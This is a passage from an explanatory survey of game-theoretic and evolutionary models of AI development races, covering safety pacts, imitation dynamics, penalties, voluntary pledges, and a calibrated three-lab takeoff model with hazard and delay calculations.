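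Higher stakes can make a pact possible. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the pact fails whatever the gap between leader and laggard. The laggard would now accept it at any gap, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share.

Paying the laggard not to race sometimes fails where sharing knowledge with it works. If the laggard takes the money and does no research, it falls further behind each year, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and would race while it still has a chance, so the leader doesn't offer the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish the leader for breaking its promise.

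The pact can survive some secrecy. Even if the laggard can do research in secret, it may choose not to when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are likely. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. But a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share, which the laggard can't distinguish from cheating.

This is in tension with Gan's analysis, because a close laggard gives the leader a reason to keep its word but also leaves the leader less time to respond if the laggard cheats. The nuclear precedent has a similar weakness. Stafford and Trager cite research finding that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of the same studies found that joining the treaty made a weapons program less likely. The bargain also seems harder to strike for AI, because ordinary products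 and dangerous systems may depend on much the same knowledge.

### Why information helps here and hurt before

Teams in the precipice model take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, whereas firms in the dynamic models find it easier to hold back when they can see each other's actions.

In the precipice model, a team makes a single choice, and beforehand it learns only how strong its rival is. In a dynamic race, a firm sees what its rival is doing while it can still respond. Stafford and Trager make the same distinction. They add that the harm in the precipice model also depends on teams knowing precisely what it takes to win, which nobody yet knows for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues got a result consistent with this when they added luck.

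One disclosure can reveal both a lab's capability and its conduct. Suppose a lab publishes test results showing that it is two months behind the leader. If the leader expects the race to end within those two months, it mainly learns that being careful could lose it the race. If the race has years to run, both labs can use the same results to check whether the other is keeping to an agreed pace. An inspector's report that a rival has no large training run under way is more about conduct, so it should add less to the danger described in "Racing to the Precipice".

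Letting developers see each other's conduct can still do harm. Firms with little trust in each other may use faster news about their rivals to wait and see what they do, as in *Racing to Ruin*. Stafford and colleagues warn that a world without secrets would also let weak laggards copy enough to become capable, and that an actor with a temporary lead would have reason to use it before others caught up.

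### Two developers and an outside supply of safety

The cutoffs and trust zones come from models with two firms. Fudenberg and Koh extend the upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* to any number of firms if all of them see every stop immediately, but they don't extend the results about slow news or trust. A third firm would give each of the others another rival to monitor and decide whether to trust. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that if trailing firms also added to the danger, one firm's exit could make the rest bolder by lowering their risk.

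Neither model explains how much a firm spends on safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the safety line rises at speed g whatever the firms do. If the firms could raise g by paying for research, both would benefit, so each would have a reason to let the other pay. A constant g also assumes steady progress, but real safety work might stall or advance suddenly. Either could move a pair of firms from one region to another without any change in their profits.

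## Simulating how safe and unsafe strategies spread

In the earlier models, developers choose their best move by reasoning about payoffs and rivals. Players in evolutionary game theory instead follow simple habits, such as always skipping safety checks, and sometimes switch to one that seems to have a higher payoff. Biologists built the theory to study which behaviours spread when successful animals leave more offspring. Social scientists use it to study behaviours that spread by copying, which they call social learning. Since 2019, a group around The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University in England, has used this approach to study when careful AI development spreads and when careless development drives it out.

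### How copying works

A typical model has a population of 100 players. Each one has a strategy, and its earnings are the average of what it gets from racing the others one at a time. Every so often, one player compares its earnings with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (the other's earnings − its own earnings)))

The parameter β is the imitation strength. When β is 0.1, a player copies another with the same payoff 50 percent of the time, one who earns 10 more 73 percent of the time, and one who earns 10 less 27 percent of the time. Because players sometimes copy those who earn less, a poor strategy can spread by luck.

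Copying can't bring in a strategy that nobody uses, so players also switch at random now and then. The modellers assume that these switches are so rare that each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. The population therefore moves from one shared strategy to another, and the modellers use the chance of each takeover to calculate the share of time, over a very long run, that everyone plays each strategy. These shares are called the stationary distribution. A 90 percent share for "always unsafe" means that everyone plays that strategy 90 percent of the time over the long run, not that labs have a 90 percent chance of cutting corners in one particular race.

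### A race in rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduces the model that the later work extends. Two players race through a number of rounds, each choosing in every round to work either safely or unsafely.

| Symbol | Meaning | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| W | Rounds needed to finish at safe speed | 100 |
| s | Speed of unsafe work (safe work has speed 1) | 1.5 |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
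| b | Market income per round, which players share in proportion to speed | 4 |
| c | Cost of safe work per round | 1 |
| p_r | Chance that a player who is unsafe throughout suffers a disaster and loses everything | varies |
| p_fo | Chance per round that others find out about unsafe work, which costs the player that round's income | varies |

The risk p_r applies to the whole race, not to each step, so a player who is unsafe in half the rounds runs half that risk. Players follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. Conditionally safe players start safely and then copy their rival's previous move.

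The model measures earnings per round, which gives speed a second reward. An unsafe player needs only 67 rounds to finish, so it earns the same prize in two-thirds of the time. If p_r is 60 percent and nobody detects unsafe work, the average earnings per round are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Two safe players split the prize, so each gets 50 a round, plus 1 from the market after paying for safety. An unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150 a round, and earns 2.4 from the market, but keeps these gains only 40 percent of the time.

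This is a prisoner's dilemma, and copying leads to the same outcome as calculation. If one of 100 safe players turns unsafe, its strategy has about a 65 percent chance of taking over when β is 0.1, compared with 1 percent for a strategy with no advantage. A single safe player among unsafe ones has almost no chance of taking over.

### The dilemma zone

In a short race the prize dwarfs the market income, so the thresholds depend only on s and p_r. Two safe players each earn B/2W from the prize, and two unsafe players each earn s × B/2W if they avoid disaster. Safe play is better for the pair when

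1 > s(1 − p_r), which rearranges to p_r > 1 − 1/s.

To find out which strategy spreads, imagine a population that is half safe and half unsafe. With the usual values, a safe player earns 50 against other safe players and almost nothing against unsafe ones, so it averages 25. An unsafe player that avoids disaster earns 150 against safe players and 75 against unsafe ones, an average of 112.5. That is 3s times as much, so safe play does better only when

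1 > 3s(1 − p_r), which rearranges to p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

Game theorists call a strategy risk-dominant if it does better than the other in an evenly split population. In a large population, the risk-dominant strategy is more likely to take over from the other than the reverse. When s is 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent.

| Risk over the race | Better for the players together | What spreads | Name of the zone |
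|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Innovation |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Dilemma |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Compliance |

Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should push for safety only in the dilemma zone, because enforcing it in the innovation zone would lower the players' average earnings. The dilemma zone covers disaster risks from 9 to 70 percent if unsafe work is 10 percent faster than safe work, and from 67 to 89 percent if it is three times as fast.

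The dilemma zone contains the two games most often used in the debate about AI races, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Within this zone, when s is 1.5 and p_r is below about 67 percent, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67 percent, it is better to be safe if the rival is safe, so the game becomes a stag hunt. In ordinary game theory, a stag hunt can end with everyone safe or everyone unsafe, but copying usually favors one of these outcomes. At a risk of 70 percent, safe players earn more only if they make up at least 82 percent of the population. In a population of 100 safe players, about 18 have to become unsafe by chance before copying spreads unsafe play to the others. If all 100 are unsafe, about 82 have to become safe by chance before copying spreads safety. Unsafe play can therefore prevail even when nobody gains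 by being the first to abandon safety.

The switch at the upper threshold is abrupt. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports a related evolutionary prediction in which unsafe play falls from 98.0 percent at medium risk to 1.9 percent at high risk.

The innovation zone depends on a questionable assumption, that players care about earnings per round. If they cared only about their total winnings, two unsafe players would share the same 10,000 as two safe ones but sometimes lose it. Safe play would then be better for the pair at almost any risk, and the dilemma zone would run from a risk of nearly zero to about 67 percent. Valuing speed makes sense if a firm that finishes early can move on to another race, or if the technology does good from the day it arrives, but it makes less sense if the race happens only once.

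The other assumption is that the winner takes everything. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) list this literature's focus on winner-takes-all races as one of its gaps, and note that open and proprietary AI models may coexist in different markets. If a safe player who came second received 30 percent of the prize, safe play would spread at risks above 56 percent, rather than 78 percent.

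### When the prize is far away

If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth almost nothing per round, so the players compete for market income. Suppose others catch unsafe work half the time. Two safe players then each earn 1 per round, while two unsafe players each earn 1.5 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. The unsafe pair earns more as long as p_r, the chance of disaster, is below 33 percent.

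Yet with these values, safe play spreads at any level of risk. When a safe player meets an unsafe one, the safe player gets the whole market in the rounds when the unsafe one is caught. At a risk of 20 percent, a safe player in an evenly split population earns 1.4 a round and an unsafe one earns 1.08. The population settles on safety and each player earns 1 a round, although it could have earned 1.2.

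Han and colleagues therefore argue that in a long race with low risk, policy should encourage risk-taking, and that less monitoring can raise welfare. When the risk is high, they find that an intermediate level of monitoring is best. But they measure welfare as the developers' average earnings, so the argument covers only harm that developers do to themselves.

Retaliation also works in a long race. Without detection, always-safe players spread only when the risk is above 64 percent, but conditionally safe players spread when it is above 25 percent, because an unsafe player gains from them for only one round before they turn unsafe too. In a short race, both kinds of safe player have the same threshold, because the unsafe player's lead from the first round is enough to win the whole prize. Making unsafe players lose their market income for many rounds after being caught also changes nothing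 in a short race, but in a long race it has an effect similar to certain detection.

A takeoff measured in months is closer to the short race than the long one. The conclusions about encouraging risk-taking therefore mostly don't apply to it, and the tools that might help are those that change who wins.

### Rewards and punishments

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds players who change their rival's speed in response to its conduct. A punisher always works safely, but it slows a rival that makes an unsafe move, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. Doing this also slows the punisher somewhat. A rewarder speeds up a safe rival through help such as sharing knowledge or staff, and it also loses speed by doing so.

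Suppose punishment brings both players to a standstill. An unsafe player then gets nothing from a race against a punisher, whereas it would win the whole prize against an ordinary safe player. In an evenly split population, punishers now spread if the payoff to a pair of punishers, 50, exceeds the payoff to an unsafe pair, 75(1 − p_r), which happens when the risk p_r is above 33 percent. This punishment removes the dilemma zone even though it slows the punisher as much as the rival. In ordinary cooperation games, punishment helps only if it hurts the offender much more than the punisher.

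Strong, cheap punishment has a drawback, because punishers can then take over even in the innovation zone, where the players would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards don't cause it, but they are weaker in most of the dilemma zone. If g is the speed that a reward gives a rival and k is the speed it costs the giver, rewarders spread when

p_r > 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3s)

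If a reward adds 3 to the recipient's payoff and takes 1.5 from the giver's, the threshold falls from 78 to 44 percent. Rewarders never last, because a safe player who accepts rewards but gives none always earns more than they do. Rewarders replace unsafe players, ordinary safe players then replace rewarders, and unsafe players return. Rewarders are rare at any given time, but they help the population leave the unsafe state.

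Han and colleagues suggest rewards when nobody knows the level of risk, and sanctions for technologies that are clearly dangerous. The advice is sensible, but the incentives in the model are very strong. A penalty of 1 cuts an unsafe player's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, and a reward of 3 quadruples a safe player's speed. Refusing to work with a leading AI lab is very unlikely to slow it by two-thirds. Penalties on that scale would probably need a government that could limit a lab's chips or stop its training runs.

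### Pledges with penalties

A regulator who punishes all unsafe work needs to know whether the race is in the dilemma zone, but risk is hard to measure before people use a technology widely. To avoid this problem, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes that players can offer to commit to safe work before each race. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and only those who break a pledge face punishment.

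The population now includes players who work unsafely and openly refuse to commit, cheats who commit and then work unsafely, and players who work safely but refuse to commit. Among those who commit and keep their word, some punish cheats and others leave the punishment to others. Players who commit work unsafely against anyone who refuses to, so a refuser gains no advantage over them.

At low risk, players who openly refuse to sign take over, and nobody punishes them for taking risks that benefit the group. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, signers who punish cheats prevail. At higher risk, safe players who don't sign prevail. The same rule therefore produces roughly the best outcome for the players at every level of risk, without anyone having to know the level.

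The result depends on effective punishment. A punisher that gives up 0.3 of its speed to slow a cheat by 1 drops to 0.7 and still beats the cheat, which drops to 0.5. If punishing also slows the punisher by 1, the punisher stops, the cheat wins, and cheats become common. An outside institution can impose the penalty instead, with similar results, although a smaller penalty does less good in the dilemma zone. The White House accord of September 2026 has no penalties, which pledges need to work in the model.

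Penalties also have to arrive in time. In the model, a player sees a broken pledge after one round and immediately slows the player who broke it, which wouldn't be possible if that player were working in secret.

### Unequal players

In the basic model, everyone races everyone else. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places players on a network, where they race and copy only the players they are connected to. On a regular grid, where each player has four neighbours, the results barely change. In a scale-free network, where a few hubs have many connections and most players have few, unsafe play becomes much rarer in the dilemma zone, though it doesn't disappear.

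A likely explanation is that neighbours copy hubs. At a risk of 50 percent, an unsafe hub earns well at first, but once its neighbours copy it, its races are worth about 38 a round, compared with 51 for a safe hub whose neighbours copy it. Since a hub's earnings add up over all its races, the safe hub becomes very attractive to copy. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each player's earnings by its number of connections, the benefit of the network vanishes.

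The next simulations convert the best-connected players (hubs), one after another, into committed safe players who never change strategy. In a short race, converting a small minority of hubs greatly reduces unsafe play when the risk is 50 percent, but has a smaller effect at 10 percent, where risk-taking is better for the group. In a long race, one committed safe player at the largest hub, out of about 1,000 players, is usually enough to make everybody safe, even when that isn't in the group's interest.

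Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that regulators could concentrate on a few influential developers. That fits an industry where thousands of companies build on a few suppliers' models and follow their practices. It is less helpful for the race between those suppliers, because five leading labs that all compete with one another are much closer to the basic model, where everyone is connected to everyone.

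### Regulators, users and journalists who adapt

The models of punishment assume that somebody is willing to punish. A regulator also has costs, and it may prefer to save money by not checking anything. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), users, AI creators and regulators form three populations, each of which copies its own more successful members. Trustworthy AI and user trust evolve together only if regulators have a reason to do their job. Governments can provide one by rewarding regulators that work well, as long as the AI isn't too risky for users. Alternatively, users can make their trust depend on how effective the regulators are, which works if enforcement isn't too expensive. (In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models take the players' places in this game.)

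Users need some way to learn what regulators and developers are doing. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add a fourth population of journalists and commentators, who can either pay to investigate or guess. Investigation spreads when

(share of users who follow the advice) × (chance that a guess is wrong) × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong) > cost of investigating

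Suppose guesses are wrong half the time, and a commentator gains 1 for being right and loses 1 for being wrong. If investigating lowers their payoff by 0.5, commentators investigate only when more than half of users follow their advice. If it lowers their payoff by 5, they never investigate unless reputation matters at least five times as much.

When commentators report accurately on developers, users avoid unsafe products, developers become safe, and regulators stop making an effort because there is little left to catch. When commentators report on regulators instead, enforcement remains necessary. Reporting on developers therefore partly substitutes for regulation in countries that have none. However, unsafe development increases when a wrong report does little damage to a commentator's reputation.

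In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) study users who deal with the same developer repeatedly and decide how often to check on it. They define trust as checking less often. In their main example, a developer earns 4 in each round that a user adopts its product, and safety costs 0.5. If the user adopts without checking, an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one unless the fine for unsafe products is above 0.5. If the user checks every time and leaves after a bad result, an unsafe developer makes one sale in ten rounds and earns about 0.4 a round, while a safe developer earns 3.5.

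Such users keep developers safe only if the cost of checking is low. In the simulations with a fine of just 0.1, developers quickly become safe when checking costs little compared with the 4 that a user gains from a safe product. When checking costs 0.5, the population goes through cycles in which users check less once developers are safe, developers then cut corners, and users start checking again. When it costs 1, users stop checking, developers exploit them, and adoption collapses.

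Bashir and colleagues find three stable long-run outcomes: users reject unsafe AI, adopt unsafe AI, or adopt safe AI. The safe outcome is stable only if the fine exceeds the cost of safety. Even then, the outcome in which users reject unsafe AI can also be stable, so a market that starts with distrust may remain distrustful after a government introduces a large enough fine.

These models supply some of the social context that Han, Leibo and colleagues found missing from race models, but they leave out the race, since each game involves one developer, who never loses a customer to a faster rival. They also assume that users can notice when a product is unsafe. That is realistic for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a system whose dangerous behaviour appears only once it is powerful enough to do great harm.

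### Copying among a handful of labs

Copying is easier to imagine among thousands of start-ups than among the few labs at the frontier of AI. The race may be over before those labs have copied each other more than once or twice, so we can learn little about them from a long-run average.

Small numbers change the thresholds as well. The formula 1 − 1/(3s) holds for a large population. If the population has Z players, the same copying rule makes safe play the likelier winner when

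p_r > 1 − (Z − 2) / (s(3Z − 2))

For s = 1.5, the threshold is 78 percent with 100 players, 85 percent with five, and 90 percent with three. With two players, safe play doesn't spread at any realistic level of risk, because players copy whoever is doing better without considering what they would earn after switching. If one lab is safe, the other is unsafe, and the risk is 75 percent, the unsafe lab expects about 38 a round and the safe one almost nothing. The safe lab therefore copies its rival, and both end up with about 19. If the unsafe lab had copied the safe one, each would have earned 51. Two labs that calculated their own interests could see this and might have stayed safe together.

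Players in the model also have better information than real labs when they decide whom to copy. They compare average earnings, which already include the chance of disaster, while a real lab sees only what has happened so far. A careless competitor looks successful until something goes wrong, and a large enough disaster would leave nobody to learn from it. Real copying could therefore favour unsafe work even more than copying in the model does.

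Han and colleagues defend the use of theory by arguing that data about an AI race doesn't exist yet, and that by the time it does, the technology may be too entrenched to control. Cimpeanu and colleagues point out that laboratory experiments support the copying rule and imitation strength they use. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players tended to do what their rival had done in the previous round, much as the conditionally safe strategy does. Bashir and colleagues reach similar conclusions when they replace copying with reinforcement learning, in which players learn from their own trial and error. This helps answer the objection that labs don't imitate each other, but trial and error needs repetition just as copying does.

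The best defence of using the upper threshold is that it doesn't depend on labs copying each other. It is also the point at which a lab that considers its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe would choose safety. Someone writing about a few labs can use the threshold this way and ignore the population and its long history. A lab that knows more about its rival should use its own estimate instead of even odds.

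Competition among more than two players in the same race makes matters worse. Han and colleagues solve a version with N players, in which safe players share the prize only if all N are safe. Safe play then spreads when

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N

With two players, this reduces to the earlier formula. With five players and s = 1.5, the threshold rises from 78 to 94 percent. Safe play is still better for the group above 33 percent, so the dilemma zone now runs from 33 to 94 percent. It widens because a larger group is more likely to include a careless player, and one is enough to take the prize from all the careful ones.

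### Who suffers in a disaster

In the basic model, a disaster harms only the careless player that caused it. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han and colleagues defend this emphasis by comparing AI with nuclear weapons and climate change. They argue that many of the most severe AI risks may fall first and most directly on developers and their immediate users. This is plausible for a faulty product or a security breach, but a system that escapes human control would threaten everyone, and most of the other race models are about that danger.

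Han and colleagues tested a version with shared risk, in which a disaster also destroys part or all of a safe rival's earnings. The thresholds of the short race don't change. This offers little reassurance, because it follows from how the model defines the loss. A disaster can destroy only a player's earnings from the race, and a safe player who races an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so it has almost nothing left to lose.

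In the long race, sharing the risk makes players less careful. If unsafe behavior is never detected, conditionally safe players spread when the risk exceeds 25 percent and is private. When the risk is fully shared, they spread only above 50 percent, because caution no longer protects them from a careless rival. Han and colleagues consider this an improvement, since risk-taking raises the players' earnings when the risk is between 25 and 50 percent.

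The thresholds in the short race are very different if players can lose more in a disaster than they have earned. Suppose the extra loss is 500 per player, ten times what a safe player makes from the prize when its rival is also safe, and s is still 1.5.

| Who bears the loss | Safe play is better for all above | Safe play spreads above |
|---|---|---|
| The careless player, who loses only its earnings | 33% | 78% |
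| Outsiders also lose 500 for each player in the race | 4% | 78% |
| Every player also loses 500, careful or not | 4% | 24% |

Counting harm to outsiders makes the dilemma zone much larger. Safety becomes better for society at a risk of 4 percent, but the players don't bear that harm, so they behave as before. The model also leaves out the public's gain from getting useful AI sooner, though that gain would have to be very large to restore the original threshold.

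If the players themselves stand to lose 500, both thresholds fall, and the dilemma zone runs from 4 to 24 percent. Some AI executives and surveyed researchers have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 15 percent, which is inside that range. In the original model, those estimates fall in the innovation zone, where the advice is to leave developers alone. The advice therefore depends more on who bears the losses than on the details of how players copy each other.

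## Fitting a race model to a takeoff scenario

Most of the numbers in the models so far only illustrate how a mechanism works. A scenario writer needs months and percentages that are consistent with each other. Modelers get these by calibration, which means choosing a model's parameters so that it reproduces a few target figures, then using it to calculate others. Economists usually take the targets from data. A growth model, for example, should match an economy's past growth before anyone trusts its estimate of the effects of a tax. No AI takeoff has happened yet, so the targets for a race model have to come from somebody's judgment.

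The main targets in Gan's model of three racing labs, including the 18-month race, come from the AI Futures Project. The model produced only the figure of 69 months under a common rule.

### The worked example

The AI Futures Project published the example in August 2026, as part of its proposals for slowing American AI companies. In the most ambitious proposal, independent assessors estimate how much existential risk each company creates, and the government caps it. To show how a cap might work, the group imagines the assessors finding that a full-speed takeoff lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the cap, the chance falls to around 40 percent while the US stays ahead of China. The group works this out as roughly 1 percent a month for each of three leading companies. It gives the numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain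 about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

The monthly figure is easy to check using cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over a period. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe is a cumulative hazard of 1.39, because 1 − e^(−1.39) is 0.75. A 40 percent chance is 0.51. Divided among three companies and 18 months, 0.51 comes to 0.95 percent per company per month. But a capped takeoff would presumably last longer than 18 months, and over 30 months the average would be under 0.6 percent. The group evidently didn't mean readers to rely much on the example.

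Gan also considers a common rule that can delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months. This limit comes from the AI Futures Project, which thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. The project puts the American lead at only about four to eight months, but expects catching up to take longer because much Chinese progress comes from American models and algorithms.

### Capability, knowledge and hazard

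In Gan's model, capability F runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end of the takeoff period. As described earlier, its growth rate, dF/dt, depends on x, the share of compute that goes to capability research. Gan makes research speed rise with the square root of research compute, lets total compute double every six months, and makes research ten times as fast with the final model as with the first. A lab at full speed puts half of its compute into capability research. It needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only 3 months for the second. For any constant research share x, these assumptions give a finishing time of T months, where

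2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50% / x)

A research share of 50 percent gives 18 months, and a share of 25 percent gives 22. Halving the share adds only four months because research speed depends on the square root of compute and compute keeps growing while the lab works.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ × y(s)

The safety yield σ is the knowledge that a month of work adds when safety gets 5 percent of compute, and y adjusts it for other shares. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab learns by studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent therefore makes learning only 1.6 times as fast.

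Capability and knowledge together determine the hazard rate:

λ = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

The first term, h, is the danger per month of having a model of that capability in use. The second, k, is the danger of moving up to a stronger model. A slower lab faces the first danger for more months and the same total amount of the second. Greater knowledge reduces both dangers.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) divides the full-speed danger equally between the two terms and puts three quarters of it in the upper half of the capability scale, which a racing lab crosses in the last three months. For such a lab, the hazard rate rises from below half a percent a month to 120 percent a month, which would make a catastrophe about 70 percent likely if it lasted a month. After that the danger stops, because Gan assumes that a top-expert AI still under human control could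 help to align its successors.

### Turning a judgment into a safety yield

Nobody has measured σ, so Gan infers it by assuming, in the worked example, that a pause would leave a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. The lab stops capability research for the first 12 months, keeps 5 percent of its compute on safety, and then develops at full speed. To keep the calculation simple, its compute doesn't grow during the pause.

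That requires a σ of 0.086. The year adds 1.03 units of knowledge, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. Cumulative hazard after the pause therefore falls from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds 0.02, and the total of 0.51 gives a 40 percent chance.

This reading stretches the example, and Gan calls it a modeling assumption. The AI Futures Project's 40 percent applies to a cap that lasts throughout takeoff and gives companies a reason to choose safer designs and withdraw models that misbehave. The group also argues that extra time is most valuable late in takeoff, when smarter AIs can help with alignment, whereas Gan credits the whole improvement to one year of research at the very beginning.

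Much depends on σ. If safety research produced nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and labs would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### What one more month is worth

Gan uses σ to calculate the value of a month, V, which is how much one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard. When all three labs put half of their compute into capability research, a month's delay lowers cumulative hazard by 10.8 percentage points because knowledge has more time to build up, but raises it by 2.6 because the labs spend longer with dangerous models. V is therefore 8.3 percentage points a month, after rounding.

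A lab compares this with what it would lose by arriving a month later. Suppose each lab's ordinary business is worth 100, the winner of the race gets a further 300, and a catastrophe would destroy all of this value. Three evenly matched labs would each expect 100 + 300/3 = 200. In the fitted model, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so arriving one month late cuts a lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. That lowers its expected value by about 5, or 2.5 percent. Waiting a month longer for its money costs another 0.25 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, for a total of 2.75 percent.

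The benefit to the lab is smaller than V because its own research creates only a third of the industry's danger. It accepts the delay only if V/3 is more than 2.75 percent, so V has to be above 8.25 percent. Gan calls this the racing hurdle. In general it is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to win (here 300 out of 600).

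| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1) × r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ × (N − 1) × π | 7.50 |
| Racing hurdle | | 8.25 |

Under a common rule, all the labs arrive a month later. No lab's odds of winning change, and the rule-maker counts the whole of V, so the only loss is the 0.25 percent from discounting. Racing labs therefore require 33 times as much added safety to accept a month of delay as they would if they decided together.

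### Results of the race

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't help a lab win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

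The labs themselves would much prefer the common rule. With the values above, a racing lab's 200 shrinks to about 48 after adjusting for the 75 percent chance of losing everything and the 18-month wait. Under the common rule, the same 200 would be worth almost 160, despite the longer wait.

The 69-month figure depends on two trends continuing for almost six years. Compute has to keep doubling every six months, which multiplies it by about 2,900. This growth, which Gan describes as a fast case, is why a lab could finish at all with 0.06 percent of the compute. Safety research has to keep producing results at the same rate, and those results must still apply to much stronger models. By month 69, the accumulated knowledge divides the hazard by about 380. Neither trend seems likely to last that long.

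With a 12-month limit on delay, the common rule leaves a 47 percent risk, which makes a one-year slowdown look weak, but that calculation gives safety only 5 percent of compute. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a lab that spends all of its compute on safety for the first 12 months. Compute quadruples in that year, so the lab can then follow the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute and keep the rest on safety. The risk falls to 8 percent even if safety research is only about 70 percent as productive as the fitted value. No company would choose this plan, because customers would get nothing for 30 months, but the comparison suggests that how labs use a delay matters about as much as its length.

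### One lab slows down

Suppose one lab adopts the common rule's 0.06 percent research share and the other two can respond. The careful lab's third of the danger almost disappears, which alone would cut the risk from 75 to about 61 percent. The other two now have better odds of winning and so more to lose, and they slow from 50 to 35 percent. The risk ends up at 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the one the common rule achieves.

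If the lab slows only to 10 percent, its rivals barely react, dropping from 50 to 46 percent, and the risk is 68 percent. If all three labs slowed to 10 percent, the risk would be 52 percent. In both cases most of the improvement comes from the careful lab's restraint. The rivals' weak response is partly due to Gan's choice of numbers. Gan sets the prize at exactly three times a lab's ordinary business, and two rivals follow a small slowdown only when the prize is above that threshold.

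### More compute for safety

The model is a poor guide to how much compute labs will put into safety, because labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers. A lab that could choose freely would move all of its customer compute into safety research. Gan therefore fixes the safety share at different levels and calculates the outcome for each.

| Safety share | Racing labs' research share | Risk if labs race | Risk under a common rule |
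|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4% |

Multiplying safety compute by five lowers the racing risk only from 75 to 53.6 percent, partly because of diminishing returns and partly because labs race harder. The extra knowledge leaves less danger for a delay to remove, so labs have less reason to wait. When 25 percent of compute goes to safety, they put every remaining chip into capability research.

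More productive safety research also makes the labs race faster. If it became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. In Gan's calculations, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. The White House accord's audits could reduce risk only by making safety research more productive.

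### Publishing everything

In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish all their capability findings slow to the common rule's pace even without a rule. In the calibration, removing the contest alone leaves the labs with a 0.33 percent research share, while publication brings it to 0.06 percent because it also removes the hazard externality. The slowdown to the common rule's pace follows from the algebra and doesn't depend on the 75 percent or any other input. But the model treats research as free, whereas a real company would need someone to pay for chips whose results go straight to its competitors.

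The AI Futures Project wants to use the same mechanism more narrowly. It would make companies publish the code and results from their safety compute, so a company that secretly used those chips for capability research would spend its own compute on results its competitors could also use. Auditors then wouldn't have to decide which research counts as safety. But the group worries that too much openness would make safety research less useful, because companies would avoid using their most advanced code in experiments they had to publish. It recommends making all AI research public under an international agreement, but is wary of the US doing so alone unless Chinese companies would steal the findings anyway.

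### The contest as a remainder

Gan concludes that the contest for the prize drives most of the race, but the calibration partly builds in this conclusion. Gan fits κ, the strength of the contest, to an assumed 50 percent research share. At that share, discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3 percent a month, and the calibration attributes the rest to the contest. That remainder would also include anything else that makes labs hurry, such as pressure from investors or fear of China.

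Gan points out that the contest's 94 percent share of the gap between the racing hurdle and the common rule's hurdle therefore follows largely from the assumed 50 percent. Gan also measures how much of the gap in risk, from 75 to 6 percent, closes when the contest is removed, which depends on the order of the changes. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 percent and closes 91 percent of the gap. If each lab already counts all the danger its own research adds, the risk is 33 percent, and removing the contest closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The average is 65 percent. The order matters this much because the effects of the contest and of the danger labs don't count multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including its chance at the prize.

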